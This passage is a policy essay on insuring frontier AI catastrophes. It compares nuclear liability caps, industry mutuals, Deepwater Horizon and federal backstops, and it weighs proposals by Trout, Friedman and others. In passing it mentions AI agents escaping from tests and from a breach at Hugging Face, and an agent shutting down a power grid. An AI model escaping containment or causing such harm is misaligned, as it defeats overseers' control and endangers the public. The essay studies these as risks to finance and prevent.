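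*Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), a later paper by the same two economists, applied the method to a Canadian reactor under ten sets of assumptions. The subsidy ranged from C$670,000 to C$208 million per reactor-year. Raising the assumed damage from the worst accident from C$10 billion to C$100 billion increased the subsidy about elevenfold. With the damage held at C$10 billion, making the accident ten times as likely increased the subsidy by only 11 percent. In the basic formula, that accident's contribution would have grown tenfold, and the discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the fitted curve.

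Anthony Heyes later wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both sets of estimates, including his own, were unreliable at best. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and sets the premium accordingly, and he thought no one there knew them. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time, that is about $39 million to $2.4 billion a year, and even the low end is 17 times his published estimate. By 2002, both sides had used the published numbers in testimony to Congress, and an expert witness had cited the $22 million in a Canadian court.

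An estimate for AI is unlikely to be any better. A legislature could still use the formula to publish the subsidy at several probabilities, as in the example above, and consider whether it would accept the highest subsidy.

### When the company could not have paid anyway

These estimates compare a capped company with one that could pay for any loss. Real companies are judgment-proof for losses beyond what they can pay, so a cap relieves them only of losses that they could have covered.

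In the earlier example, a $500 billion accident has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and liability is capped at $40 billion. A developer with $30 billion of assets gains nothing from the cap, since it would run out of money before reaching it. A developer with $100 billion would pay $60 billion less after an accident, an expected saving of $60 million a year. Only a company with at least $500 billion gets the full expected saving of $460 million a year. The cap is therefore most valuable to the richest companies, which could best compensate victims.

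This objection is correct about the company's gain but does not reduce the victims' uncovered loss. If the $100 billion developer pays only $40 billion, victims bear $460 billion, of which $60 billion is due to the cap and $400 billion to the limits of the developer's wealth. A legislature should report both amounts, because compulsory insurance or a public fund could reduce the second even if the cap stayed the same.

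A developer's assets are also hard to measure. Its stock market value mostly reflects expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out within days. Victims could collect from the company's cash, computers and other businesses, but they could not rely on its share price.

### What form an AI cap could take

**A fixed sum** is the easiest to insure against, because everyone knows the maximum. It is the same for a small laboratory and a company like Google, and it has to be adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the NRC makes this adjustment to nuclear premiums every five years. A yearly adjustment would be just as simple.

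A cap tied to revenue would rise with a company's ability to pay. If the cap were twice annual revenue, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would have a $40 billion cap, and a start-up with $200 million would have a $400 million cap. But the start-up's model might be just as dangerous. A developer could also have little revenue because it kept its best model for internal use.

**A cap tied to computing power** would track the danger more closely, since more computing power usually makes a model more capable. The link weakens as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power, and an old formula would then set the cap too low. A developer could also lower its liability costs by training a model just below a threshold.

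For small reactors of 10 to 100 megawatts, nuclear law bases the insurance requirement on capacity and the number of people living nearby, up to a maximum of $74 million (Congressional Research Service, 2018). AI has no equivalent of the local population, but the number of agents a developer runs and the systems those agents can reach would serve a similar purpose. These measures are better suited to an insurance requirement, which a regulator can revise every year, than to a liability cap, which victims and investors need to know in advance.

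A rising cap suits a young industry. The cap could start at $20 billion and rise by $5 billion a year, on top of inflation, unless Congress voted to stop the increases. Developers who opposed the increases would have to persuade Congress to act, whereas the nuclear cap lost value for 25 years because Congress did not act. Tying increases to how much cover insurers will sell would be less dependable, since private nuclear cover has not grown in real terms since 1957.

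An exception for gross negligence would remove the cap from a company that had been extremely careless. The Price-Anderson Act has no such exception. The exception would help only if the company had assets worth more than the cap, and lawyers could argue for years over whether the company had been careless enough to lose the cap's protection. The scheme could pay victims up to the cap at once and leave that argument for a later case about damages above that amount.

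A statute can require insurance without capping liability. It could require a developer to carry $20 billion of insurance and leave it liable for any further damages out of its own assets. The insurer would owe no more than the policy limit, whether or not the developer's liability was capped. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a limit on liability, but this is true only if the developer must insure everything it might owe. Japan requires insurance for its reactors without capping liability, though the amount it required before Fukushima was far too small.

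Unlimited liability with a large insurance requirement looks like the better starting point, because it lets victims claim against the assets of the richest companies and costs insurers nothing extra. A legislature might still offer a cap if developers would accept strict liability only in exchange for one.

### Trout's $200 billion

Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would lead to little extra care, because safety spending barely responds to potential losses of that size. He offers no data about how spending responds.

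Suppose a developer is insured for its full liability and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. A safety measure that halved that chance would reduce its expected liability by $100 million a year under a $200 billion cap and by $250 million a year without a cap. Removing the cap would therefore change the decision about any such measure that costs between those two amounts. Trout's claim holds if no such measures exist, perhaps because developers lack knowledge rather than money. But it fails if they could buy substantially better monitoring or slower testing for $150 million a year.

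This example unrealistically assumes full insurance. Trout expects insurers to offer at most about $500 million in coverage, so a $200 billion requirement would be 400 times what they might sell. Raising the cap from $200 billion to $500 billion would make no difference to an uninsured developer with $100 billion of assets, because it would go bankrupt before reaching either cap. His conclusion may therefore be right for most developers, but for a different reason.

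Lower activity is not necessarily a bad result. If a developer would run fewer agents once it had to pay for the harm they might do, some of the agents' work was probably worth less than the risk it created.

### When a cap doesn't hold: Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required an offshore operator to pay the full cost of cleanup but capped its liability for other damages at $75 million.

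In June 2010, after talks with the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion, about 267 times the cap, into a fund for claims. It later told a federal court that it would not invoke the cap. By 2018 BP put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion, although that includes cleanup and government penalties that the cap never covered.

The law gave BP weak protection because the cap did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and states could impose their own liability. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent in a ruling on penalties. BP also faced political pressure. Some senators wanted to raise the cap to $10 billion retroactively, and BP needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. Congress never passed the increase, but BP had already promised $20 billion.

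A large frontier developer might do the same to keep its government contracts and customers. The formula would then overstate the cap's value to the developer. But BP could afford to be generous because it had profitable oil fields to sell and years of earnings ahead. A smaller operator with the same well would have had good reason to invoke the $75 million cap.

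## Sharing losses among rival developers

BP could afford to put $20 billion into a claims fund. Most frontier developers could not do that alone, but several together might. American nuclear law makes every reactor operator contribute when the damage from another operator's accident exceeds that operator's insurance, and the operators also share an insurer and a team of inspectors. Three proposals would adapt parts of this arrangement to AI. Unlike nuclear utilities, which seldom competed with one another, AI developers are racing to build the same product.

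### The three nuclear bodies

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does | How it promotes safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), 1956 | Insurance companies | Insures operators against claims from the public | Inspects plants and adjusts premiums |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), 1979 | Plant operators | Inspects and grades plants | Peer pressure, and reports to the NRC |
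| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), 1980 | Plant owners | Insures owners against their own losses | Requires INPO membership and charges less for good grades |

Few insurers would risk $500 million on a single plant, so American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) pools money from many insurance companies, which jointly sell one policy and split the claims. ANI (2021) told the Department of Energy that it was probably the only source of nuclear liability insurance in the country. Its engineers inspect plants and recommend changes, separately from the NRC and INPO, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. They also give each plant an engineering rating that raises or lowers its premium, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

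NEIL covers losses such as a wrecked reactor or months without electricity to sell. It is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. According to the credit rating agency AM Best, NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium after a very large loss, though it has never done so. To make sure they could pay, members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral.

INPO sells no insurance. The federal commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered it as a model for the oil industry and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011):

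1. About 20 inspectors spend two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks on site. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities just for that inspection.
2. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.
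4. NEIL looks at the grades and charges the best plants lower premiums.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected and graded each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. It kept the grades from the public but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited unless it arranged equivalent oversight, and none had left.

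### The Peach Bottom firings

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by Philadelphia Electric. According to Trout's summary of Joseph Rees's account in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO, INPO got the company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

INPO's own letters show a slower and more open process. Its inspectors found declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the chief executive. In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to improve conduct in the control room. They found operators sleeping on shift. When management failed to fix the problem, the engineers told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987.

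In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board. He called the staff's behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held senior management responsible. He also asked the company to show the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners. The company's president, John Austin, sent it to the NRC on January 29. Austin resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

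INPO had spotted the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings and its lowest grade did not fix it. Fixing it took whistleblowers and a regulator with the power to close the plant. INPO could then push out managers it had failed to persuade. A similar body for AI would be much weaker unless the government could stop a developer from running a dangerous model.

### Whether peer inspection made reactors safer

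American reactors became safer after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. The spill commission gave INPO part of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some of INPO's inspections lacked rigor and that an inspector paid by the industry has a conflict of interest.

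Other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and every owner saw from the $975 million cleanup what an accident could cost. Since every American operator belongs to INPO, nobody can compare members' plants with similar plants run by non-members.

Trout observes that the Three Mile Island accident happened even though ANI already insured the plant. He takes this as a sign that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at getting an industry to police itself. One accident is weak evidence for that, especially because ANI, NEIL, INPO and a stricter NRC have all monitored the plants since then.

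NEIL also had an easier job than an AI mutual would. It insures owners against damage to their own plants, which they badly want to avoid anyway. A liability mutual pays outsiders, and its members might save as much money by fighting claims as by preventing accidents.

A shared reputation can also encourage companies to keep quiet. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, according to Trout, and they did. An AI mutual should therefore have to give its accident findings to a regulator, even if its members object.

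### Friedman's shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. This is the simplest of the AI proposals and creates no new insurer. It is modeled on the state guaranty system for insurance, in which surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's policyholders.

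Each developer would pay in proportion to the risk it posed. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the developer's computing use, model size and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks by formula.

If a developer caused $60 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, three rivals with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20 would split the other $40 billion, paying $20 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion. If the second rival had halved its score to 15, it would owe about $7.1 billion, and the other two would make up the difference.

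That gives developers a strong incentive to lower their scores, but Friedman's measures mostly reflect a developer's size. A developer that monitored its agents better would still have the same computing power and revenue, so it would owe as much as before. A formula that included an inspector's grade, like INPO's, would reward developers for being careful as well as for being small.

A developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the harm, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the rivals owe nothing until the responsible company runs out of money. He adds that the same hazard exists today, since victims already bear whatever a bankrupt company cannot pay. His plan would move that loss to rivals, who are better placed to pressure a reckless company.

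Friedman admits that bankrupting a developer could backfire if it was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company bought its assets. He therefore considers other thresholds, such as a fixed sum. The rivals' payments could then be loans to the responsible company. This version would probably suit victims better, because a bankruptcy court might take years to work out the shortfall.

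Friedman expects developers to share safety tools and agree on outside audits once they are liable for one another's accidents. Trout points out that reactor operators had owed retrospective premiums since 1975 but created neither INPO, their safety body, nor NEIL, their mutual insurer, until after Three Mile Island. This is a fair warning that shared liability may not be enough to make rivals police each other, but it is weak evidence because an operator then risked only $5 million per reactor, while developers under Friedman's proposal could lose billions.

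The developers would still need a right to inspect each other. Without it, a developer could owe $12 billion for a rival's mistake it had no way to detect. The plan also needs an annual limit on what each remaining developer pays, as in nuclear law, or one company's failure could bankrupt the next.

### Trout's compulsory insurance

Trout would have developers pay in advance. His 2025 article proposes an insurance mandate for the few companies at the frontier, with these terms:

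- **Amount:** cover of about $2 billion or more for each developer.
- **Risks:** only specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the ones they usually avoid, such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons.
- **Insurer:** one with a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best. A captive, meaning an insurer that belongs to the company it covers, would not qualify.

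The ban on captive insurers matters because a company like Google could otherwise meet the requirement by moving money to a subsidiary. No outsider would then examine its models or challenge its view of the risk. Trout contrasts his plan with a mandate for many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover. Under such a mandate, he expects insurers to compete on price, exclude catastrophes if the law allows it, and wait for claims before studying the risk.

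The $2 billion requirement is four times what Trout expects existing insurers to sell, because it is meant to force the creation of a new insurer. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool of insurers like ANI. Trout expects such a pool to cost developers more than a mutual and do less for safety.

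The threat has to be credible. If the mandate took effect before either insurer existed, frontier developers would have to stop work, and Trout says halting AI for lack of insurance would defeat the purpose. A legislature could start the required coverage at $300 million, roughly what OpenAI reportedly has now, and raise it on fixed dates.

Two billion dollars is 1 percent of Trout's illustrative $200 billion cap. It would cover 28 accidents the size of Three Mile Island, but less than 3 percent of the compensation TEPCO has paid for Fukushima. The requirement would do more to give an insurer's engineers access to the developers than to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

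### The 2026 plan for a mutual

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (September 2026), centers its plan on a mutual. They argue that liability law will not manage frontier risks well enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than expert investigations of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

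Members would have their own money at stake in all three tasks. After an incident like the breach at Hugging Face, engineers from other developers would have a financial reason to find out how the agents escaped, because the next escape could cost them too. A mutual that insured every developer would also have good reason to fund research, because it would gain from every accident the research prevented.

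Trout, Dattani and Kvist take their model from fire insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. Fire suits the argument because a careless household can burn down its neighbors' homes. But Philadelphia's householders could see whether a house was brick, while AI developers would have to let inspectors study models they keep secret.

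Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurer where Trout has worked. They know the market well, but their company could profit from rules that make AI insurance more important.

The mutual's power would depend heavily on whether the law required insurance. If insurance were optional, a developer that disliked the mutual's standards could leave and operate uninsured. If it were compulsory and only the mutual sold it, a developer that lost cover would have to shut down, and the mutual would in effect be an industry-owned licensing agency.

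### Shipowners and law firms

Utilities had little to lose by helping each other, since most sold power in their own territories. Shipowners compete for the same cargo, yet they have shared losses since 1855 through protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers that cover claims by crews, cargo owners and other third parties. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) reports that 12 clubs now insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

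The clubs share large losses in layers. A shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and all 12 share the cost above that. They jointly buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion, and can collect money from their members to pay larger ones, up to about $9 billion. A club can raise a shipowner's fees or refuse to cover a ship that fails its safety requirements.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, health care and hiring. Companies that sell AI systems and the larger businesses that use them would have to join. These pools would spread losses over far more members than a mutual of frontier developers would, and frequent small claims would help each pool set its prices. They are better suited to losses from a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants than to losses from an agent that shuts down a power grid.

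Friedman's example is closer to AI in that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients and guard confidential information. Shipping and law show that fierce rivals can share liability, but not that they would do so for a catastrophe none of them has experienced, or let each other inspect the product that gives them their advantage.

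### Too few members, and one flaw in all of them

If a nuclear accident cost $10 billion more than the operator's insurance, the operators of 95 reactors would owe about $105 million per reactor. If one of five AI developers failed and left the same amount unpaid, the other four would owe an average of $2.5 billion each.

One advantage of having few developers is that each would have a much stronger reason than a reactor owner to prevent a rival's accident, and only a few rivals to watch. A company that owned four of the 95 reactors would pay about 4 percent of the shared loss, whereas each of four surviving developers would pay about 25 percent.

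A flaw common to all the developers would be harder to handle. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover from a mutual for $160 million a year. The mutual would collect $800 million a year and need two and a half years of premiums to pay one full claim, leaving aside its expenses. If it could also charge members ten times their premium, as NEIL can, it could raise another $8 billion, enough to pay four more full claims. But if all five had trained their models with the same faulty method, the mutual might owe $10 billion, and it would have to collect the money from the companies that had just had the accidents.

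An accident at one company can weaken the others. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors stopped for several years, so the utilities that had to help pay for TEPCO's accident lost income from their own plants. AI developers that depend on investors could find it difficult to raise money just when the mutual asked them to pay. Collecting more in advance and buying reinsurance from companies outside the AI industry would help, but would not cover the largest losses, and a mutual should not promise to pay those.

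### Secrets and the race to release

The spill commission doubted that the oil industry could copy INPO exactly, because oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities and feared that inspections would reveal their technology to competitors. AI developers have even more trade secrets to protect. An engineer on loan from Google who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI might learn how it trains its best model.

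The mutual could use its own permanent staff for sensitive inspections, as ANI does, and tell other members only the inspection grade and the lessons learned. INPO already removes a plant's name before it shares lessons with the industry. These measures would protect secrets, but the mutual would lose some of the expertise that visiting engineers bring. It would also have to match AI developers' salaries, as INPO matches nuclear salaries. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010. Five developers splitting a budget of that size would each pay about $20 million, which they could easily afford.

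Competition is a deeper problem than secrecy because a developer that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer to be careful but none trusts the others to do the same. If an accident bankrupted one developer, the survivors could also gain its customers, which would offset part of what they had to pay for the accident. Nuclear utilities gained much less from the failure of a neighboring utility.

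There are some signs that developers would accept a common rule. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to limits on developing more powerful models (do Rosario, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). But that is one scientist's proposal, and the utilities agreed to police themselves only after an accident had frightened them all. Compulsory insurance would not have to wait for an accident, since every developer would take on the same cost at the same time.

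### Newcomers and antitrust law

Joint insurance can also protect established companies from new competitors. An attempt to raise the liability cap for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill stalled partly because small operators said they could not afford the higher premiums.

A start-up would have the same difficulty. At 8 percent of the limit, which is within the range insurers have suggested for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year, most of the revenue of a developer that takes in $200 million. Trout suggests letting smaller developers carry less cover, in proportion to their activity. But a small developer's model could be just as dangerous, so it would be safer to require the same cover and lower only the premium. The larger members would then subsidize newcomers, and could reasonably insist on inspecting them.

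Trout replies that his ban on captive insurers would help competition. If the largest companies could insure themselves, smaller ones would have to look for cover in a market that barely exists. A mutual with every developer in it would insure the smaller companies too, as long as the law required it to admit any developer that met its published standards.

Members of a mutual can also vote on how it is run, and Trout sees this as a way to stop one overconfident developer from releasing a dangerous model. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of companies deciding alone. If five developers each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 percent. Members could catch the error by voting, but they could also vote to keep a rival's better and safer model off the market.

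American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts judge many of them by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the damage to competition. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably pass, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. Afroze also wants Congress to give AI pools some immunity. At least one developer seems to take the legal risk seriously, since Amodei has requested a federal waiver.

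The antitrust exemption should be narrow. Sharing incident reports and safety tests does little harm to competition, and an agreement on minimum safeguards is fairly easy to defend if newcomers can meet them. The exemption need not cover agreements on prices. Agreements to delay a release are the hardest case because they might prevent a catastrophe or simply protect the leading company's sales. The mutual insurer could be allowed to refuse cover for a model it considered dangerous, but the developer should be able to appeal to a regulator, since the members who voted against the model would be the developer's competitors.

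## Government cover and how to price it

A mutual with five members could not pay for a $100 billion AI disaster. Victims would bear the loss unless the government stepped in, and a government that promises to do so has to decide what to charge for that cover. The three American programs that best show how to provide it have charged by size or charged nothing.

### Indemnification, reinsurance and the expected bailout

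Suppose a developer owes victims $30 billion and has a $10 billion insurance policy. With indemnification, the government would pay the $20 billion that the policy does not cover. With reinsurance, the government would reimburse the insurer for part of the $10 billion, and the developer would still owe the other $20 billion.

Reinsurance suits losses that hit many policyholders at once. FDD (2025) argues that cyberattacks can hit companies of any size, in any place or industry, so insurers need more expensive capital to cover them and sell fewer policies. Federal reinsurance would lower that cost. A fault in a widely used AI model would spread in much the same way.

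The government can reinsure only cover that an insurer has agreed to sell, and Trout expects no insurer to sell a frontier developer more than about $500 million. If the government took on everything above that amount, an insurer might sell a $10 billion policy. The government would then hold 95 percent of the cover, and the insurer would have little reason to study the largest accidents.

A government might pay even without a formal program, as Japan's did when it kept TEPCO solvent. Cristian Trout, on a page about his project for the MATS research fellowship, suspects that a disaster would force the American government to act as insurer of last resort, either for one developer or for society. Developers who already expect a rescue have free cover, and a formal program could start charging them for it.

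The program risks turning a possible rescue into a certain one. Trout himself warns that a badly designed backstop would subsidize AI companies. A legislature could reduce that risk by promising to pay victims while letting the developer's shareholders lose their investment. Those terms are much harder to impose during a crisis.

### The nuclear indemnity fee

From 1957, the government charged reactor operators for its $500 million indemnity. The Price-Anderson Act set the fee at $30 a year per megawatt of thermal capacity, with reductions as private insurers took over more of the risk. A reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity, typical of later large plants, would have owed $90,000 a year at the full rate.

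At that price, the government would have broken even if each reactor caused one full $500 million payout about every 5,600 years. The fee was 180 times too high if the AEC's one-in-a-million estimate for the worst accident was right. It could have been too low if accidents were as frequent as insurers' 1981 premiums implied, but most of the accidents those insurers expected would have cost too little to reach the government's layer.

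The government never had to pay for an accident at a large commercial reactor, but the fee gave operators no incentive to improve safety. An operator with well-trained staff and a remote site paid as much as a careless one with a reactor of the same size near a city.

### Terrorism reinsurance

After the September 11 attacks, insurers began to withdraw terrorism cover, and Congress responded in 2002 with a reinsurance program. Insurers must offer the cover to businesses, which are free to refuse it. Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* describes how the government shares the losses:

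1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an attack that caused more than $5 million in losses.
2. Losses from all certified attacks that year must exceed $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums for the kinds of insurance in the program.
4. The Treasury repays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that deductible.
5. If total insured losses pass $100 billion, the Treasury pays nothing toward the excess, and neither do the insurers.

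An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. That comes to $300 million, and the Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

The government charges no premium for its terrorism insurance cover, as the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* points out, but it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on insurance policies. When losses are fairly small, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of what it paid. For the largest losses, it may choose to collect nothing, so taxpayers have the least protection in the most expensive attacks.

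The surcharge would not reward safety either, because it would fall on policyholders across the country whatever precautions they had taken. This matters less for terrorism than it would for AI, because the owner of an office tower can do little to stop an attack, while an AI developer decides how to train and test its own model.

The deductible would also work badly for AI. If an insurer sold one developer a $500 million policy for $40 million a year, a deductible of 20 percent of that premium would be $8 million. After a full loss, the insurer would pay about $106 million and the Treasury about $394 million. A fixed deductible would work better in a market with so few customers, because it would not shrink when the insurer had little other AI business.

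The program has never paid a claim, but GAO found that it had helped to stabilize the terrorism insurance market and that without the program, insurers would probably limit their cover or leave some markets.

Congress meant the federal terrorism insurance program to last three years, but Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that efforts to develop a long-term private replacement have had little apparent success. The program now expires at the end of 2027. The House and Senate have both voted to extend it to 2034, but Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reports that they still had to agree on one version. Either bill would keep the program running for more than 30 years, and a temporary AI backstop might be just as hard to end.

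### Space launches and maximum probable loss

Since 1988, companies that launch rockets from the United States have had to insure against harm to the public up to an official estimate of the damage, called the maximum probable loss. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post by SWK on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three layers:

- **Private insurance** pays claims up to the estimate. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of this cover, or more than it can get at a reasonable cost.
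- **The government** may then pay up to $1.5 billion in 1988 money, roughly $4 billion today.
- **The launch company** is liable for anything beyond that.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, estimates the largest loss to the public that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. Engineers can work this out from the rocket's flight path, its reliability and the number of people living below.

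If the FAA required $100 million of insurance and an accident cost $300 million, the insurer would pay the first $100 million. The government could pay the other $200 million, but only if Congress approved the money. No accident has yet required the government to pay.

A company that moves its flight path away from a town may need less insurance, so this scheme gives some reward for safety. The reward stops at the top of the private layer, because the government charges nothing for the layer it covers.

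Nobody can confidently estimate a one-in-a-thousand AI loss, so a regulator could not calculate a one-in-ten-million loss. It could instead base the insurance requirement on disaster scenarios, like those the Treasury gives terrorism insurers, but it would still have no probability to use in setting a fee.

| Program | What the government charges | Has it paid? | Does the price reward safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
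| Early nuclear indemnity | Yearly fee based on reactor power | No, for large commercial reactors | No |
| Terrorism reinsurance | Nothing in advance; a surcharge after some losses | No | No |
| Space launch indemnification | Nothing | No | Only through the private layer |

### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

Trout considers pricing the critical challenge in designing a good backstop. His AI Disaster Insurance Program is meant for catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover, and it would indemnify the developers themselves:

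1. A developer pays a compulsory fee for each training run that the program covers.
2. The government surveys experts, including people at the developers, about how likely such a run is to cause a catastrophe.
3. A scoring system rewards the experts for answering honestly.
4. The government sets the fee from their estimates, so a developer can lower its fee by fixing the dangers they identify.
5. If a catastrophe happens, the government pays the claims against the developer.

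Charging in advance avoids the judgment-proof problem. The hypothetical $1 billion firm that would not buy a $5 million safety system would pay $50 million a year if charged a fee equal to its expected harm. If the system halved the risk and the experts recognized this, the fee would fall by $25 million, and the firm would buy the system.

**How the scoring works.** The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the MIT psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each expert for an opinion and for a prediction of how others will answer. An opinion earns points if it proves more common than the group predicted. The prediction loses points for being wrong. With equal weight on both parts, the score is:

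Score = ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share) + Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The sum covers every possible answer, and the average is a geometric mean, so the average predictions need not add up to 100 percent.

Suppose the government asks experts whether a planned training run has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Forty percent answer yes and 60 percent answer no. On average, the experts predicted that 25 percent would answer yes and 72 percent would answer no.

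| | Expert who answers yes and predicts 35% yes | Expert who answers no and predicts 10% yes |
|---|---|---|
| Points for opinion | ln(40 ÷ 25) = +0.47 | ln(60 ÷ 72) = −0.18 |
| Points for prediction | −0.01 | −0.31 |
| Total | +0.46 | −0.49 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An engineer who has seen agents escape from tests might expect half of her colleagues to answer yes, while someone who has never seen an escape might expect 15 percent. The engineer therefore thinks others will underestimate how common her view is, so she expects to score best by stating it. In theory, answering honestly is each person's best strategy when the group is large and everyone else is honest too.

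Trout would use the fees to support safety research through quadratic financing, a matching formula that favors projects with many contributors. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the program would add to their contributions. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would therefore receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, compared with $4 million if one developer gave the same total.

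Money spent on research cannot also pay victims, but saving it would help them little. At $50 million a year, a fund would take 1,000 years to save enough for a $50 billion catastrophe, so taxpayers would have to pay most of the claims either way.

### Where Trout's program could fail

**Developers could collude.** Suppose 40 of 100 experts would honestly answer yes, but 25 of them work for developers and agree to answer no. The share answering yes falls to 15 percent. If the average predictions stay the same, the method now penalizes the 15 experts who still honestly answer yes with a score of −0.51 for their opinion, while everyone who answers no scores +0.17.

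Developers would have a strong reason to try this, because lowering the estimated chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent would save a developer $50 million per training run. The government could hardly pay experts enough to compete with that. It could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee, but rivals would still benefit from a general belief that training is safe. If it ignored every developer, it would lose the inside knowledge that was the reason for including them.

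**Honest experts can be wrong.** In the best-known test of the method, a 2012 study, more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when they believed the scoring would reward honesty. They were reporting what they had done, whereas no expert knows the chance that next year's model will cause a catastrophe. The experts whom the AEC polled in 1957 may well have believed their one-in-a-million figure. Better scoring could have revealed what they thought, but they would still have lacked an accident record on which to base an estimate.

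**Computing power is a poor basis for the fee.** It is the easiest measure of a training run to check, but a fee based on it would become outdated as quickly as a liability cap based on it. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the fee for an equally dangerous model would fall from $90 million to $10 million in two years. A regulator would have to keep revising the formula or test each model's abilities directly. A fee on training also would not reflect later changes in risk, such as when a developer gives an old model access to payment systems.

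**Some catastrophes would cost more than any government could pay.** A $10 trillion loss would be roughly twice what the federal government collects in a year, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Trout's fee could still discourage developers from taking such risks, because they pay it before any loss occurs. It would then work as a tax on risk, since the insurance would be worth little.

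Even a tax requires an estimate of the expected loss. The Congressional Budget Office valued each death at $5 million in its nuclear study, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $40 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then justify a $40 billion fee, and a one-in-a-billion chance would justify $40 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so for extinction risks a ban or a required safeguard is easier to defend than a price.

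### Henson's insurance for everyday AI

In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) uses Price-Anderson as a model for less extreme risks. Her examples include risk management tools in health care and autonomous vehicles. She argues that companies can buy only limited commercial insurance because AI harms do not fit the usual principles of risk pricing. She proposes government-backed insurance with a pricing model and an oversight system, so that companies can keep developing AI and victims receive compensation.

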